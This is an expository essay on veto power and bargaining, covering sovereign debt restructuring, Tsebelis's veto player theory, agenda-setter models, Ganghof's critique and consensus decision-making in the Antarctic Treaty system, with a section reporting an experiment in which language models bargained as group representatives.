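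The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the case of two owners in 1838, using the example of brass makers who buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. The legal scholar Michael Heller named the general problem the tragedy of the anticommons in 1998. He had been puzzled that shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and organisations each held some right over a shop, and any of them could block its use.

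Every town in the canal example charges too much, even though none is bluffing and each knows exactly how much traffic it will lose.

### What the others don't know

Funding a project is harder when players don't know how much it is worth to one another, because anyone asked to pay according to their benefit has a reason to understate it. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that with enough players, each of whom knows only their own benefit and can refuse to take part, this incentive can make a worthwhile project almost impossible to fund under any scheme.

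Suppose the barrier costs 20 per town, and each town values it at either 50 or 10, with equal probability. Only the town knows which. The average value is 30, so with a hundred towns the barrier is almost certain to be worth building. One might try to charge high-value towns 30 and low-value towns 10, which would raise the required 20 per town on average.

A high-value town could then save 20 by claiming to be a low-value one. It will be honest only if lying would make the barrier less likely to go up. Let H be the chance that the barrier goes up when a given town reports a high value, and L the chance when it reports a low one. A low-value town will pay at most 10L on average. A high-value town will pay at most 50(H − L) more than that, which is the value to it of the better chance that an honest report brings. These payments can cover 20 per town whenever the barrier goes up only if H −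 L is at least two-thirds of L.

But among a hundred towns, one report can hardly matter that much. Averaged over the towns, no scheme can make H − L larger than about 0.08. This limits L to 0.12 and the overall chance of a barrier to about 16 per cent. With ten thousand towns, the limit on the overall chance is below 2 per cent. If the towns could make everyone pay 20, they would build the barrier and everyone would be protected, but each low-value town would be 10 worse off than with no barrier and no payment. The right to refuse protects the low-value towns from that loss, but it also lets high-value towns claim to be low-value ones.

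### Hold-outs in experiments

In one set of experiments, groups divided a sum that shrank every time they failed to agree. Some sessions used majority rule and others required unanimity. Individuals rejected more offers under unanimity, and a single rejection was enough to block a deal, so these groups lost more money to delay. But they also divided the money more equally, and everyone got something.

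More rejections needn't lead to a worse result if waiting can be worthwhile. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020) had committees divide a sum whose size varied at random, so it sometimes made sense to wait for a larger one. Committees that needed unanimity did at least as well as those that used majority rule. Their advantage was largest when settling too early was expensive, and they seldom delayed without good reason. A rule that slows agreement is a handicap only when the group needs speed, as it usually does when a debtor is running out of money.

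### Sovereign debt

A company that can't pay its creditors can go to a bankruptcy court, which can impose a settlement on all of them. States have no such court, so a government that can't pay its bondholders has to ask them to accept less. For most of the twentieth century, bonds issued under New York law let a government change the payment terms only if every affected holder agreed.

Governments got around this by offering to swap old bonds for new ones that paid less, which gave each bondholder a decision something like a threshold game. Suppose a government owes 100 on each of a hundred bonds and could afford to pay 60 on each. If nearly everyone accepts 60, it can pay the last few holders in full, so each holder would like to be one of those few. If too many hold out for this reason, the swap fails and they may all recover much less than 60.

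Argentina became the best-known case. It defaulted in 2001, and holders of about 93 per cent of the debt accepted swaps in 2005 and 2010 that cost them most of what they were owed. Some investment funds had bought old bonds cheaply and sued for full payment. A federal judge in New York then ruled that Argentina couldn't pay the people who had accepted the swaps unless it also paid the hold-outs. The ruling gave the funds a veto over every later payment on the new bonds, which they had lacked over the swaps. Argentina refused to pay the funds and defaulted again in 2014. In 2016 a new government settled with the four largest hold-outs for about $4.65 billion.

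Collective action clauses are the main remedy. They let the holders of a large majority of the debt, typically 75 per cent by value, change the payment terms for everyone. Bonds under English law had long contained them, and they became standard under New York law after Mexico included them in a bond issue in 2003. They turn an n-of-n rule into something close to a k-of-n rule, and because the new terms bind the minority, refusing no longer brings full payment.

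The early collective action clauses applied to each bond issue separately, so a hold-out with enough money could block a change to a single issue. For a $1 billion issue, a fund needed just over $250 million at face value, which cost about $75 million if the bonds were trading at 30 cents on the dollar. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, hold-outs blocked the change in about half of its issues under foreign law, and Greece went on paying those bonds in full.

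Since 2014 the standard clause has allowed a single vote across all of a country's bond issues. Under such a vote, a blocking share of $60 billion of debt would cost about $4.5 billion at the same price. When Argentina restructured again in 2020, its clauses let it pool votes across issues, and the new terms eventually covered 99 per cent of the foreign-law bonds in the offer.

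## Vetoes over policy and the power to propose

Argentina and its bondholders bargained over money, which they could have split in any proportion. When players bargain over a policy, the same policy applies to all of them. Three towns that share a flood barrier all get the same height, and a town that blocks a change may want a different height instead of a payment.

George Tsebelis built the best-known theory of such vetoes, first in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and later in his book *Veto Players* (2002). He compares presidential, parliamentary, two-party and multiparty systems by a single measure, how easily each can change its policies. He uses "policy stability" to mean the difficulty of moving far from the status quo. He treats it as neither good nor bad, since whether people want it depends on whether they like the current policy.

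### Three towns and one height

Suppose three towns can change the height of their barrier only if all three agree. Town A wants it 2 metres high, B wants 5 and C wants 9. Each prefers heights closer to its ideal, and no town can pay another. The winset of the status quo is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to it.

If the barrier is 6 metres high, A and B want to lower it and C wants to raise it, so the winset is empty and the height stays at 6. The same happens at any height from 2 to 9, because every change would leave A or C worse off. These heights make up the unanimity core, the set of policies that no unanimous agreement can replace.

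If the barrier is 12 metres high, all three towns want it lower. A and B would accept any reduction. C would accept any height between 6 and 12, because 6 and 12 are equally far from its ideal. The winset therefore runs from 6 to 12, and C, the town with the least to gain from a change, sets the lower limit.

If a fourth town, D, which wants 4 metres, also has a veto, the winset is still 6 to 12, because D would accept any reduction from 12. The core is still 2 to 9. In Tsebelis's terms, A and C absorb D. They also absorb B, since A and C alone would produce the same winset and core.

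This is because a town choosing between two heights prefers the one on its own side of the midpoint between them. If A and C are on the same side of the midpoint, so is every town between them. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) proves the general version for policies with several dimensions, such as a barrier's height and length. With three veto players, the core is the triangle formed by their ideal points, and they absorb any player whose ideal point lies inside it.

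A fourth town that wanted 11 metres would accept only heights between 10 and 12, so the winset would shrink to that range and the core would stretch from 2 to 11. The number of veto players can therefore be a poor guide to how constrained policy is, because two who want very different policies constrain it more than ten who agree.

### Who counts as a veto player

Tsebelis distinguishes institutional veto players, which a constitution creates, from partisan veto players, which party politics creates. In the United States, the institutional veto players are the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Partisan veto players are typically the parties in a coalition government. To count a country's veto players, he starts with the institutions, replaces any chamber that has a stable majority with the parties in that majority, and then drops the players whom others absorb.

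In France, the president can refuse to sign government ordinances but has no such veto over laws passed by parliament. When François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in the 1980s, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority passed the same measures as laws instead. The majority would have had no reason to take this longer route if the president had been from its own side.

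Counting a chamber's parties as veto players, instead of the chamber itself, implies that a stable majority makes policy harder to change than shifting majorities do. Suppose five parties each hold a fifth of the seats. If any three can combine to pass a law, no party has a veto. But if three form a lasting government, each of them has one, and the winset shrinks.

Tsebelis sees the same effect in the European Union. Its governments had decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the Union passed hundreds of laws, and the single market was complete within five years. Other things also changed in those years, so the example illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it.

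Sometimes the real threshold is higher than the official one. Ordinary bills need a simple majority in the US Senate, but ending a filibuster, in which senators hold up a vote by prolonging debate, takes 60 of 100 votes. Tsebelis uses this to explain the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that about as many important laws passed when one party controlled the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. If major bills need votes from both parties anyway, a president from the other party makes less difference.

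Absences can also raise a threshold. In some procedures, the European Parliament can propose amendments only with a majority of all its members, so if a third of them are absent, an amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of those present.

### What the proposer gains

The winset contains the policies that could pass. Which one does pass depends on the agenda setter, the player who chooses what to propose to the others. Suppose one town can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The table shows the result for different starting heights. Where a proposal is at the edge of the winset, the actual offer would be slightly inside it.

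| Current height | Winset | If A proposes | If B proposes | If C proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Empty | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 to 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 14 | 4 to 14 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The right to propose has no value when no change can pass, and it becomes more valuable as the winset grows. A player whose veto is absorbed can still affect the outcome by proposing. B's vote adds no constraint to those of A and C, but if B proposes when the barrier starts at 14 metres, it ends up at 5 metres, a height that neither A nor C would have chosen.

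Tsebelis takes the unusual view that the legislature sets the agenda in a presidential system, because it writes the bills and the president can only accept or refuse them. In a parliamentary system, he argues, the government sets the agenda. He points to Bill Clinton's health plan, which congressional committees changed in so many contradictory ways that its supporters gave up on it. He also quotes the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the common people would never have an equal share in government while their tribunes had only a veto.

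An agenda setter who can make one proposal after another may do better still. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, model a legislature whose members foresee what will follow each vote. They find that, under a condition that holds in many settings with rich sets of policies, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial policy. Unlike these legislators, a player with a veto can protect itself by refusing every proposal and keeping the status quo.

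### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what a single offer achieves when the proposer knows what the responder wants. Let the status quo be 0, and let the responder's ideal be r, which is above 0. The responder prefers a policy x to the status quo if x is closer to r than 0 is, which means that x lies between 0 and 2r. The proposer picks the policy in that range that it likes best:

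- If the proposer's ideal is 2r or less, it proposes its ideal and gets it.
- If the proposer's ideal is beyond 2r, it proposes 2r, the furthest policy the responder will accept.

Suppose there is no barrier at present. The responding town wants one 3 metres high, and the proposing town wants one 10 metres high. They build a 6-metre barrier, which leaves the responder no better off than with no barrier, despite its veto. The proposer takes the whole gain. Similarly, in Nunnari's model, described in the last section, a veto player who could never propose got no more than it started with.

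The proposer benefits from a bad status quo. If the status quo is s instead of 0, and s is below r, the furthest acceptable policy is 2r − s. Suppose voters want a school budget of $10 million and can only accept or reject the school board's figure. The board can get $20 million if rejection would leave the schools with nothing, but only $12 million if it would leave them with $8 million.

Oregon made a change of this kind in 1987. Before then, when voters rejected a school district's proposed levy, the district often fell back to little or no spending from that source. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening a low fallback.

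### Why vetoes happen at all

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the responder never vetoes a proposal. The proposer knows exactly what the responder will accept, so it either offers something acceptable or keeps the status quo. Presidents do veto bills, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail. Either the proposer is unsure what the responder will accept, or the players care about something besides the policy.

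There is no barrier, and the proposing town wants a 10-metre one. The responding town wants either 4 or 6 metres, and only the responder knows which. The proposer thinks 6 is 90 per cent likely. It knows that a town wanting 4 metres would accept at most 8, while a town wanting 6 would accept 10. Each metre of barrier is worth 1 to the proposer.

| What the proposer offers | Result if the responder wants 4 | Result if it wants 6 | Proposer's average gain |
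|---|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 8 metres | 8 metres | 8 |
| 10 metres | Veto | 10 metres | 9 |
| A choice of 2 or 10 metres | 2 metres | 10 metres | 9.2 |

If the proposer can make only one offer, it should ask for 10 metres and accept a 10 per cent risk of a veto. A veto leaves both towns with nothing, although each would have preferred 5 metres.

Letting the veto player say what it wants before the proposer makes an offer, as in Steven Matthews's 1989 model, would not help these two towns. A town that wants 6 metres prefers 8 to 10, so it too would say that it wanted 4. Talk is informative only if some responders want nearly the same thing as the proposer. A town that wants 9.5 metres, for example, would rather have 10 than 8, so it would tell the proposer to go ahead. In Matthews's model the veto player can therefore convey at most two messages, that it will go along or that it threatens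 a veto. The proposer responds to a threat by offering a compromise, which the veto player may still reject.

In the last row of the table, a town wanting 6 metres is equally far from 2 and 10, so it takes 10 if ties go the proposer's way, while a town wanting 4 takes 2. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies menus like this when the veto player's ideal could lie anywhere along the line. Under reasonable conditions, the proposer does best by letting the veto player choose any policy between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. One sufficient condition is that, within this range, the veto player's ideal is more likely to be near the status quo than near the proposer's ideal. The veto player then often gets exactly what it wants, although the proposer designed the menu. Legislatures offer something similar when they authorise spending up to a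 limit and let the executive choose the amount.

Proposers can also make another offer after a veto, which gives the veto player a reason to refuse proposals it likes. Barack Obama once vetoed a bill but promised to sign it if Congress addressed his concerns. In the barrier example, suppose the proposer starts at 10 metres and comes down to 8 after a refusal. A patient town that wants 6 metres will refuse 10 and wait for 8, so the proposer might as well have offered 8 at the start.

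*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) describes a way round this called leapfrogging. The proposer opens with a little under 2 metres. A town wanting 4 accepts, because it expects the next offer to be 10, which it likes less than no barrier. A town wanting 6 refuses, which reveals what it wants, so the proposer has no reason to offer less than 10 next. If delay does little harm, the proposer gets almost the 9.2 that the menu would bring.

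Besides leapfrogging, there are equilibria in which the proposer starts high and quickly gives way. The proposer can even end up worse off than if it could make only one offer. Ali and colleagues suggest that the prevailing norms decide which equilibrium players reach, which leaves open how an outsider could predict the result.

In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron explains some vetoes as attempts to build a reputation. A president who vetoes a bill may persuade Congress that he is harder to please than it thought, and so win concessions in the next version of the bill. Other explanations drop the assumption that players care only about policy. For example, Congress may send the president a popular bill that it knows he will veto, so that voters blame him.

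### Proposals the responder can't judge

The proposer can also know more than the responder about what is on offer. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) show in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* how this can make a responder reject proposals that would benefit it, even when the two sides mostly agree.

In their example, the proposer privately sees several workable policies and offers one. A policy with value x gives the proposer x and the responder 2 − x, while the status quo gives both 0. The values are random and average 1, so a policy chosen at random gives each side 1 on average, and 86 per cent of policies benefit both.

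But if the responder can never tell one policy from another, the proposer offers the one with the highest x rather than one at random. With three policies to choose from, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, which leaves the responder 0.17 on average, so it accepts. A fourth policy raises the average to 2.08. The responder would now lose on average by accepting, so it refuses everything, and the extra option leaves the proposer worse off.

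Suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge the offer. The proposer must choose between its favourite and a policy that an informed responder would also accept. If uninformed responders always accepted, the proposer would offer its favourite so often that they would do better to refuse. If they always refused, it would offer only policies that benefit both sides, and they would do better to accept. In equilibrium, an uninformed responder accepts 17 per cent of the time.

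The proposer offers something good for both sides in 84 per cent of cases, but only 34 per cent of its proposals pass. The proposer's average payoff is 0.58 and the responder's is 0.10. If the proposer let a random draw pick the policy, its average payoff would be 0.90 and the responder's 1.03. Ali, Mihm and Siga see this kind of suspicion in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and the British parliament's rejections of Theresa May's Brexit deal, where members asked why the negotiators had settled on those terms.

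### Do more veto players mean fewer laws?

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis tested his theory on laws about working time and working conditions in Western Europe. Governments whose veto players were further apart on the political spectrum produced fewer significant laws. But the total number of laws rose with the number of veto players, so countries with many veto players who were far apart passed many minor laws and few major ones.

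His argument about government deficits can be tested more sharply, because a rival theory predicts something different. Some economists expect countries with many veto players to run larger deficits, since every party in a coalition wants money for its own supporters. Tsebelis expects these countries to keep running the deficits they ran before, whether large or small. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players had kept to their old pattern, with high deficits in indebted Italy and low ones in Switzerland, while single-party governments could change theirs. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries. Federal systems kept inflation low in developed countries and high in developing ones.

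Later tests have had mixed results. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) studied labour-market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000. It argues that veto players limit how far ministers, who control proposals in their own field, can shift policy towards their party's goals. *No Irish Need Apply* (2010) tested the theory on significant Irish laws passed between 1949 and 2000 and found that Ireland's parties and institutions fit the theory's basic assumptions poorly.

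### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, thinks veto power so obviously matters that showing it again proves little. The difficulty is deciding who the veto players are and what they want. Researchers usually infer preferences from the behaviour they are trying to explain, so with enough flexibility they can find a veto player behind almost any outcome. For example, when a powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, one scholar kept the veto explanation by splitting the government into separate players.

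Measuring preferences raises problems too. The labour-law study used experts' judgements to place parties on a general left–right scale, which may be a poor guide to their views on working hours. Ganghof also calculates that the most divided government passed only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship between division and lawmaking is no longer statistically significant without four governments, three of which lasted unusually long and so had more time to pass laws. Tsebelis reports that the relationship holds when he controls for how long governments lasted, which answers part of the objection, but not the part about the scale. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the scale and kept the theory.

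Preferences can also change. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, governments elsewhere followed, including left-wing ones in Australia and New Zealand. One comparison found smaller cuts in countries with several veto players, which Tsebelis took as support for his veto player theory. Ganghof asks why left-wing parties wanted such cuts, and he thinks the American reform changed what finance ministers believed about the effects of taxes. If it also changed the minds of other veto players, their number should have mattered little. In Australia, the cuts passed even though the Senate could have vetoed them.

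The dispute over who counts as a veto player is clearest with minority governments, which need opposition votes to pass laws. Tsebelis doesn't count the opposition as a veto player. He assumes such a government sits near the centre and controls the agenda, so it can find some party that prefers its proposal to the status quo. Ganghof replies that an opposition party may reject a proposal it prefers to the status quo because voters will credit the government for it.

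He measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the largest distance from its ideal that a party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. Suppose the status quo is 12, the government wants 9 and the opposition wants 2. An opposition that cares only about policy has a ratio of 1, so it accepts anything below 12 and the government gets 9. With a ratio of 0.6, the opposition accepts only policies within 6 of its ideal, so the government has to offer 8. The more an opposition party fears helping the government, the larger the concession it can win with its veto.

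When a coalition has more parties than it needs for a majority, the others can outvote one of their partners. Tsebelis still counts every party in such a coalition as a veto player, arguing that partners can't keep overruling one another and stay together. He concedes that a party will sometimes let a policy pass to avoid a crisis, and that it is then not a veto player. His results are consistent with this, since the link between veto players and laws is stronger in coalitions that need every party's votes.

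Courts are harder for Tsebelis's theory to explain. He expects politicians to appoint judges who share their views, so that the court adds no effective veto of its own. Ganghof argues that in German tax policy, judges and politicians both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but parties also had to consider budgets and elections. Because the constitutional court did not, it became a crucial veto player.

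Ganghof concludes that Tsebelis has given political scientists a coherent framework more than a testable theory. That seems a fair judgement of the labour-law evidence but a little harsh on the findings about deficits, where two theories made different predictions and one predicted better. Ganghof also doubts that all veto players are equivalent. He and a co-author develop this point in *Equilibrium Veto Players* (2016), using 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 to argue that institutions with the same formal veto differ systematically in how much they constrain governments.

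### Who blocked the deal?

The record of a failed vote shows who voted no but not what else the proposer could have offered, and a refusal that looks obstructive may be a reasonable response to a bad offer. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, ran an experiment that recorded both the votes and the offers the proposer could have made.

Copies of one AI language model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the one offer to put to a vote, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group got its fallback. The table gives the points at stake in one game.

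| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the requester asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requester voted no because the offer would have lost its group 9 points, so all three groups got their fallbacks. Either compromise would have left everyone better off, and one would have given the proposer 6 points more than the plan the requester had asked for.

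The final experiment used 60 such games with Alibaba's model Qwen3-Next-80B. In every game, the representative whose group stood to lose had asked for a plan that was good for all three groups. Each game had two versions. In both, the proposer saw all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. In one, it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan.

Of the 60 games in each version, 6 ended in a plan that helped everyone without the counts, and 31 did with them. Choosing a plan at random would have put such a plan to the vote in about 30 of the 60 games, and always offering the requested plan would have done so in all 60. Across both versions, voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. The requester vetoed the other 83, each of which would have lost points for the requester's group.

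These vetoes did not depend on private information. The proposer could see every payoff and still offered plans that the requester had good reason to refuse. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer would never do this. The counts raised the success rate by summarising figures the proposer already had. A proposer that fails to work out how others will vote can therefore cause vetoes much as an uninformed one does.

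In an earlier experiment, Ali compared voting rules using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The experiment used 12 games with conflicting interests, each played with two versions of the messages. In each game, exactly one plan was good for everyone. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each reduced one group's points. Under unanimity, only 2 passed, both good for everyone. Requiring all three votes would have stopped all 15 harmful deals, but it didn't lead the proposers to find the good plan.

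In the GPT-4.1 games under unanimity, the other representatives made 24 counteroffers and never suggested the plan that was good for everyone, so the proposer was not the only one to miss it. In the Qwen games, by contrast, the requester had named a good plan every time, but only the proposer could put it to a vote. Both models date from 2025, and each experiment used a single model in all three roles, with known payoffs and one final offer. Human negotiators or newer models might propose better plans.

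## Why players who could block often stand aside

The voters in Ali's experiment vetoed every offer that would have cost their own group points, but governments are much more restrained. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, compared what the 15 governments of the European Union wanted, according to people close to the negotiations, with how they voted in the Council, where their ministers meet. The votes were on 48 controversial proposals from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. If each government had voted against every proposal it liked less than the status quo, about a quarter of the 719 votes would have been rejections, but only 14 were.

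Sixteen of the proposals needed unanimity, so a single government could have blocked any of them. König and Junge's calculation predicts 47 no votes out of 240 on these proposals, but governments cast none.

### Support, stand aside or veto

Players who could block a proposal often stand aside partly because it can pass without their active support. Under unanimity in the Council, an abstention lets a proposal pass. Many international bodies go further and decide by consensus, which usually means only that nobody objects strongly enough to block. A member can let a proposal through without liking it or even commenting on it.

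Van Elteren and Kleshnina model this by giving each member three responses: support, stand aside or veto. A proposal passes if nobody vetoes it. Assuming that nobody else does, a member compares support and veto with standing aside:

- Support is better than standing aside if h > Δ.
- Veto is better than standing aside if G > βL, where G = −h − Δ − v − b.

Here h is how strongly the member favours the proposal, and it is negative for an opponent. Δ is what a member loses by taking a public position either way, v is the extra loss from blocking, and b is what a member gains whenever the body reaches a decision. G is therefore the immediate gain from blocking. L is the future cooperation that a veto would destroy, and β is the weight the member puts on that cooperation, which is lower if the member is impatient or doubts that the body will last.

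Suppose the towns on the coast form a council that decides by consensus. Taking a public position lowers a town's payoff by 2, blocking lowers it by a further 3, and any decision is worth 5, so G = −h − 10. For the last column, suppose also that a veto would lose the town future cooperation now worth 20 to it.

| How much the town favours the proposal (h) | Gain from supporting | Immediate gain from blocking (G) | Best response with no future at stake | Best response with 20 at stake |
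|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | −18 | Support | Support |
| 1 | −1 | −11 | Stand aside | Stand aside |
| −6 | −8 | −4 | Stand aside | Stand aside |
| −25 | −27 | 15 | Veto | Stand aside |
| −40 | −42 | 30 | Veto | Veto |

With 20 at stake, three of these towns stand aside. One mildly likes the proposal, another mildly dislikes it, and the town at −25 holds back only to protect later dealings. If the council had only the first four towns, the proposal would pass, and the minutes would not show how differently they felt.

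There is some evidence that taking a position can harm a player. Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite Stéphanie Novak's finding that European ministers sometimes avoid recording their opposition because voters at home might blame them for losing.

### The least willing member sets the limit

A proposer who expects a veto can ask for less. In a version of the model where proposals vary in size, an opponent loses g per unit and lets through any proposal no larger than (b + v + βL)/g.

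Say the council wants to ban building within some distance of the sea. With the same numbers as before, b + v + βL is 5 + 3 + 20 = 28. Town A loses 0.2 per metre, town B 0.4 and town C 1.4. A will accept up to 140 metres, B 70 and C 20, so the council can adopt at most 20 metres. If ten more towns like B joined, the limit would still be 20. If C's loss per metre fell by half, the limit would double to 40.

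In this model, it matters how far the least willing opponent will go, but not how many opponents there are. Tsebelis's theory is similar in that players with intermediate views add no constraint. In a stag hunt, by contrast, every extra player whose cooperation is needed raises the confidence that the others must have.

A proposer who wanted 100 metres but asked for 20 would face no veto. Without C, the council could have adopted 70 metres, so C's power to block would have reduced the policy by 50 metres without C using it.

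When several members want a proposal to fail, each would prefer that another veto it, because one veto is enough and whoever casts it is worse off than the other opponents. This is a volunteer's dilemma, so in theory a veto can become less likely as the number of opponents grows, unless they agree on who will object. Some members who never veto may be relying on one who does.

### How far the future can stretch restraint

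Van Elteren and Kleshnina show in full how the loss L arises in one case. Two members take turns making proposals indefinitely. A proposal of size x, between 0 and 1, gives x to the proposer and takes x from the responder. A veto lowers the responder's payoff by c. In ordinary play, each proposer asks for the same x and the other member stands aside. After a veto or any other departure, both members propose only measures that pass but change nothing and are worth 0 to everyone.

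A responder who stands aside loses x now, gains x in the next round as proposer, loses x in the round after that, and so on. If it values each round at δ times the round before, the total is

−x + δx − δ²x + … = −x/(1 + δ)

A responder who vetoes loses c now and gets 0 in every later round. The responder therefore stands aside as long as x/(1 + δ) ≤ c, so x can be as large as c(1 + δ).

With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, a member will accept a demand of up to 0.9. A member who cared only about the current round would accept at most 0.5. Concern for future rounds raises this limit, but always to less than double, because δ is below 1.

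Restraint depends on members taking turns. If the same member always had to respond, its losses from standing aside would total x/(1 − δ), and with these numbers it would accept no x above 0.1. The prospect of future losses would then be a reason to veto, because a veto would end them. Restraint should be rarest among members who expect to lose on every issue.

### Why freedom to compromise weakens the threat

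The arrangement works only if, after a veto, both members would keep making proposals that are sure to fail. The responder then has no cooperation left to protect, so it will let through any demand up to 0.5, the cost of a veto. The proposer therefore does better by demanding 0.5 than by carrying out the punishment, which gives it nothing.

The responder can anticipate this. If it vetoes a demand of 0.9, it loses 0.5 now, but from the next round the two members take turns collecting 0.5, starting with the responder. Those future gains are worth 0.5/1.8, or 0.28, when the next round arrives, and 0.22 today. The responder therefore vetoes, because it loses only 0.28 overall, compared with 0.5 from standing aside on 0.9 in every round where it responds. Repeating the comparison for other demands gives a limit of 0.5, the same as if there were no future rounds.

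The members still agree in every round, but on smaller measures. Van Elteren and Kleshnina identify several rules that would restore the threat: allowing only the original demand or a measure with no effect, setting a minimum size above 0.5, or charging a member at least 0.5 for changing the expected proposal. These rules are risky. If members respond only to the current proposal and ignore past behaviour, no measure with any effect passes when there are no options between a measure with no effect and 0.9.

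A valuable future can also undermine the threat to veto when members can repair a broken relationship. In a second version of the game, proposals are either modest or demanding, and letting one pass during a dispute gives a 65 per cent chance of returning to normal. Members are supposed to stand aside on demanding proposals in normal times and veto them during a dispute. With van Elteren and Kleshnina's payoffs, this is credible when both members follow the same rule only if the chance of another round is between about 0.22 and 0.34. Below that range, future rounds are worth too little to protect. Above it, a member in a dispute would rather make peace than veto.

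Simple learning programs also played this game in pairs, with 1,000 pairs at each of 207 settings, for two million rounds. The programs started with no strategy and came to favour the actions that had given the best results. When the game was very likely to continue, 95 per cent of the final rounds ended in agreement, and in most of those the responder stood aside. Yet only 0.3 per cent of the pairs had learned rules that neither member could gain by breaking at any point, even during disputes. Disputes took up about one round in a thousand, so the programs had little practice at them.

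The 0.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the set-up. When the programs started with high expectations of every action, 38 to 39 per cent of pairs passed the same check, although they agreed less often. The payoffs don't come from any real institution, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The simulations do show that parties can agree steadily even when their threats would fail if tested.

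### Sixty years of consensus in Antarctica

The states that govern Antarctica decide by consensus at a regular treaty meeting, where any state present with decision-making rights can block a substantive measure. They have governed this way for more than sixty years without agreeing on who, if anyone, owns the continent.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina collected 1,595 working papers that governments submitted to these meetings between 1991 and 2025. They could classify 366 as proposals with a known outcome that would either revise an existing arrangement or create a new one.

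| | Revisions (276) | New arrangements (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted at the meeting where submitted | 80% | 38% |
| Recorded as not agreed at that meeting | 2% | 7% |
| Adopted within two meetings | 97% | 83% |

The figures for two meetings cover only proposals that sought a formal measure and whose later history is known. The meeting rarely refused even new arrangements outright. It put off 30 per cent of them or referred them elsewhere, and agreed to another 24 per cent without adopting a formal measure.

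Some of the 42-point gap in immediate adoption is due to differences in the kinds of proposal. After adjusting for subject, period and the route by which a proposal reached the meeting, van Elteren and Kleshnina estimate the gap at 28 points, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 41. The adjusted gap in adoption within two meetings is only 10 points and could be as small as 1. Other reasonable ways of matching proposals to later measures give estimates of 5 to 8 points, and the true gap could be zero. There is therefore good evidence that new arrangements take longer to be adopted, but only weak evidence that they fail more often in the end.

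The model may explain the delay. A revision usually asks for a little more than members have already accepted, so it is less likely to exceed what the least willing member will allow. But the treaty also requires regular reviews of many management plans, which produce routine revisions. And every arrangement that comes up for revision has already passed once, so revisions exclude the hardest cases.

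China has blocked special protection for the emperor penguin but supported a narrower measure. In 2022 every other member of the treaty's environmental committee supported protecting the species, but China's objection stopped the committee from recommending it. In 2025 China co-sponsored a revised management plan for a single penguin colony, at Amanda Bay, and the meeting adopted it. China still opposed protection for the whole species. In May 2026 it again called that step premature, Russia backed China, and the meeting postponed the question until the following year.

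Other histories show proposers giving ground, with mixed results:

- In 2022 China and Russia objected to the expansion of two protected marine areas. The United States withdrew the expansion and kept the original areas, the fisheries commission for the region approved the new plan in 2023, and the treaty meeting adopted it in 2024.
- Supporters of a large reserve in the Ross Sea revised their plan repeatedly from 2012. Changes met China's concerns in 2015 and Russia's in 2016, and the commission adopted it that year.
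- Supporters of a reserve off East Antarctica cut their plan from seven areas to three by 2015. It was still a draft in 2025.

These records are good evidence that proposers adapt to objections, but poor evidence of why members let things pass. When a state blocks one draft and stays silent on the next, its silence could mean satisfaction, resignation or worry about later meetings. Minutes also seldom record who actively supported a measure, which makes it hard to count how often members stand aside. If the documents prove that, out of 100 adopted measures, somebody stood aside on 10 and everybody spoke in favour of 25, the true number with at least one member standing aside could be anything from 10 to 75.

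Van Elteren and Kleshnina also noticed the pattern before they measured it, and they used AI models to help classify outcomes, so a new set of records would be a fairer test. States also don't always act on the measures they adopt. The treaty meeting adopted measures on tourism insurance in 2004, liability for environmental damage in 2005 and passenger landings in 2009, but none has entered into force because not enough states have approved them. A state that dislikes a measure can therefore stand aside at the meeting and later withhold its approval.

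### Trading votes in the EU Council

In the Antarctic model, players hold back because getting along is valuable in general. König and Junge give a more specific reason why vetoes are rare in the EU: governments trade favors with one another.

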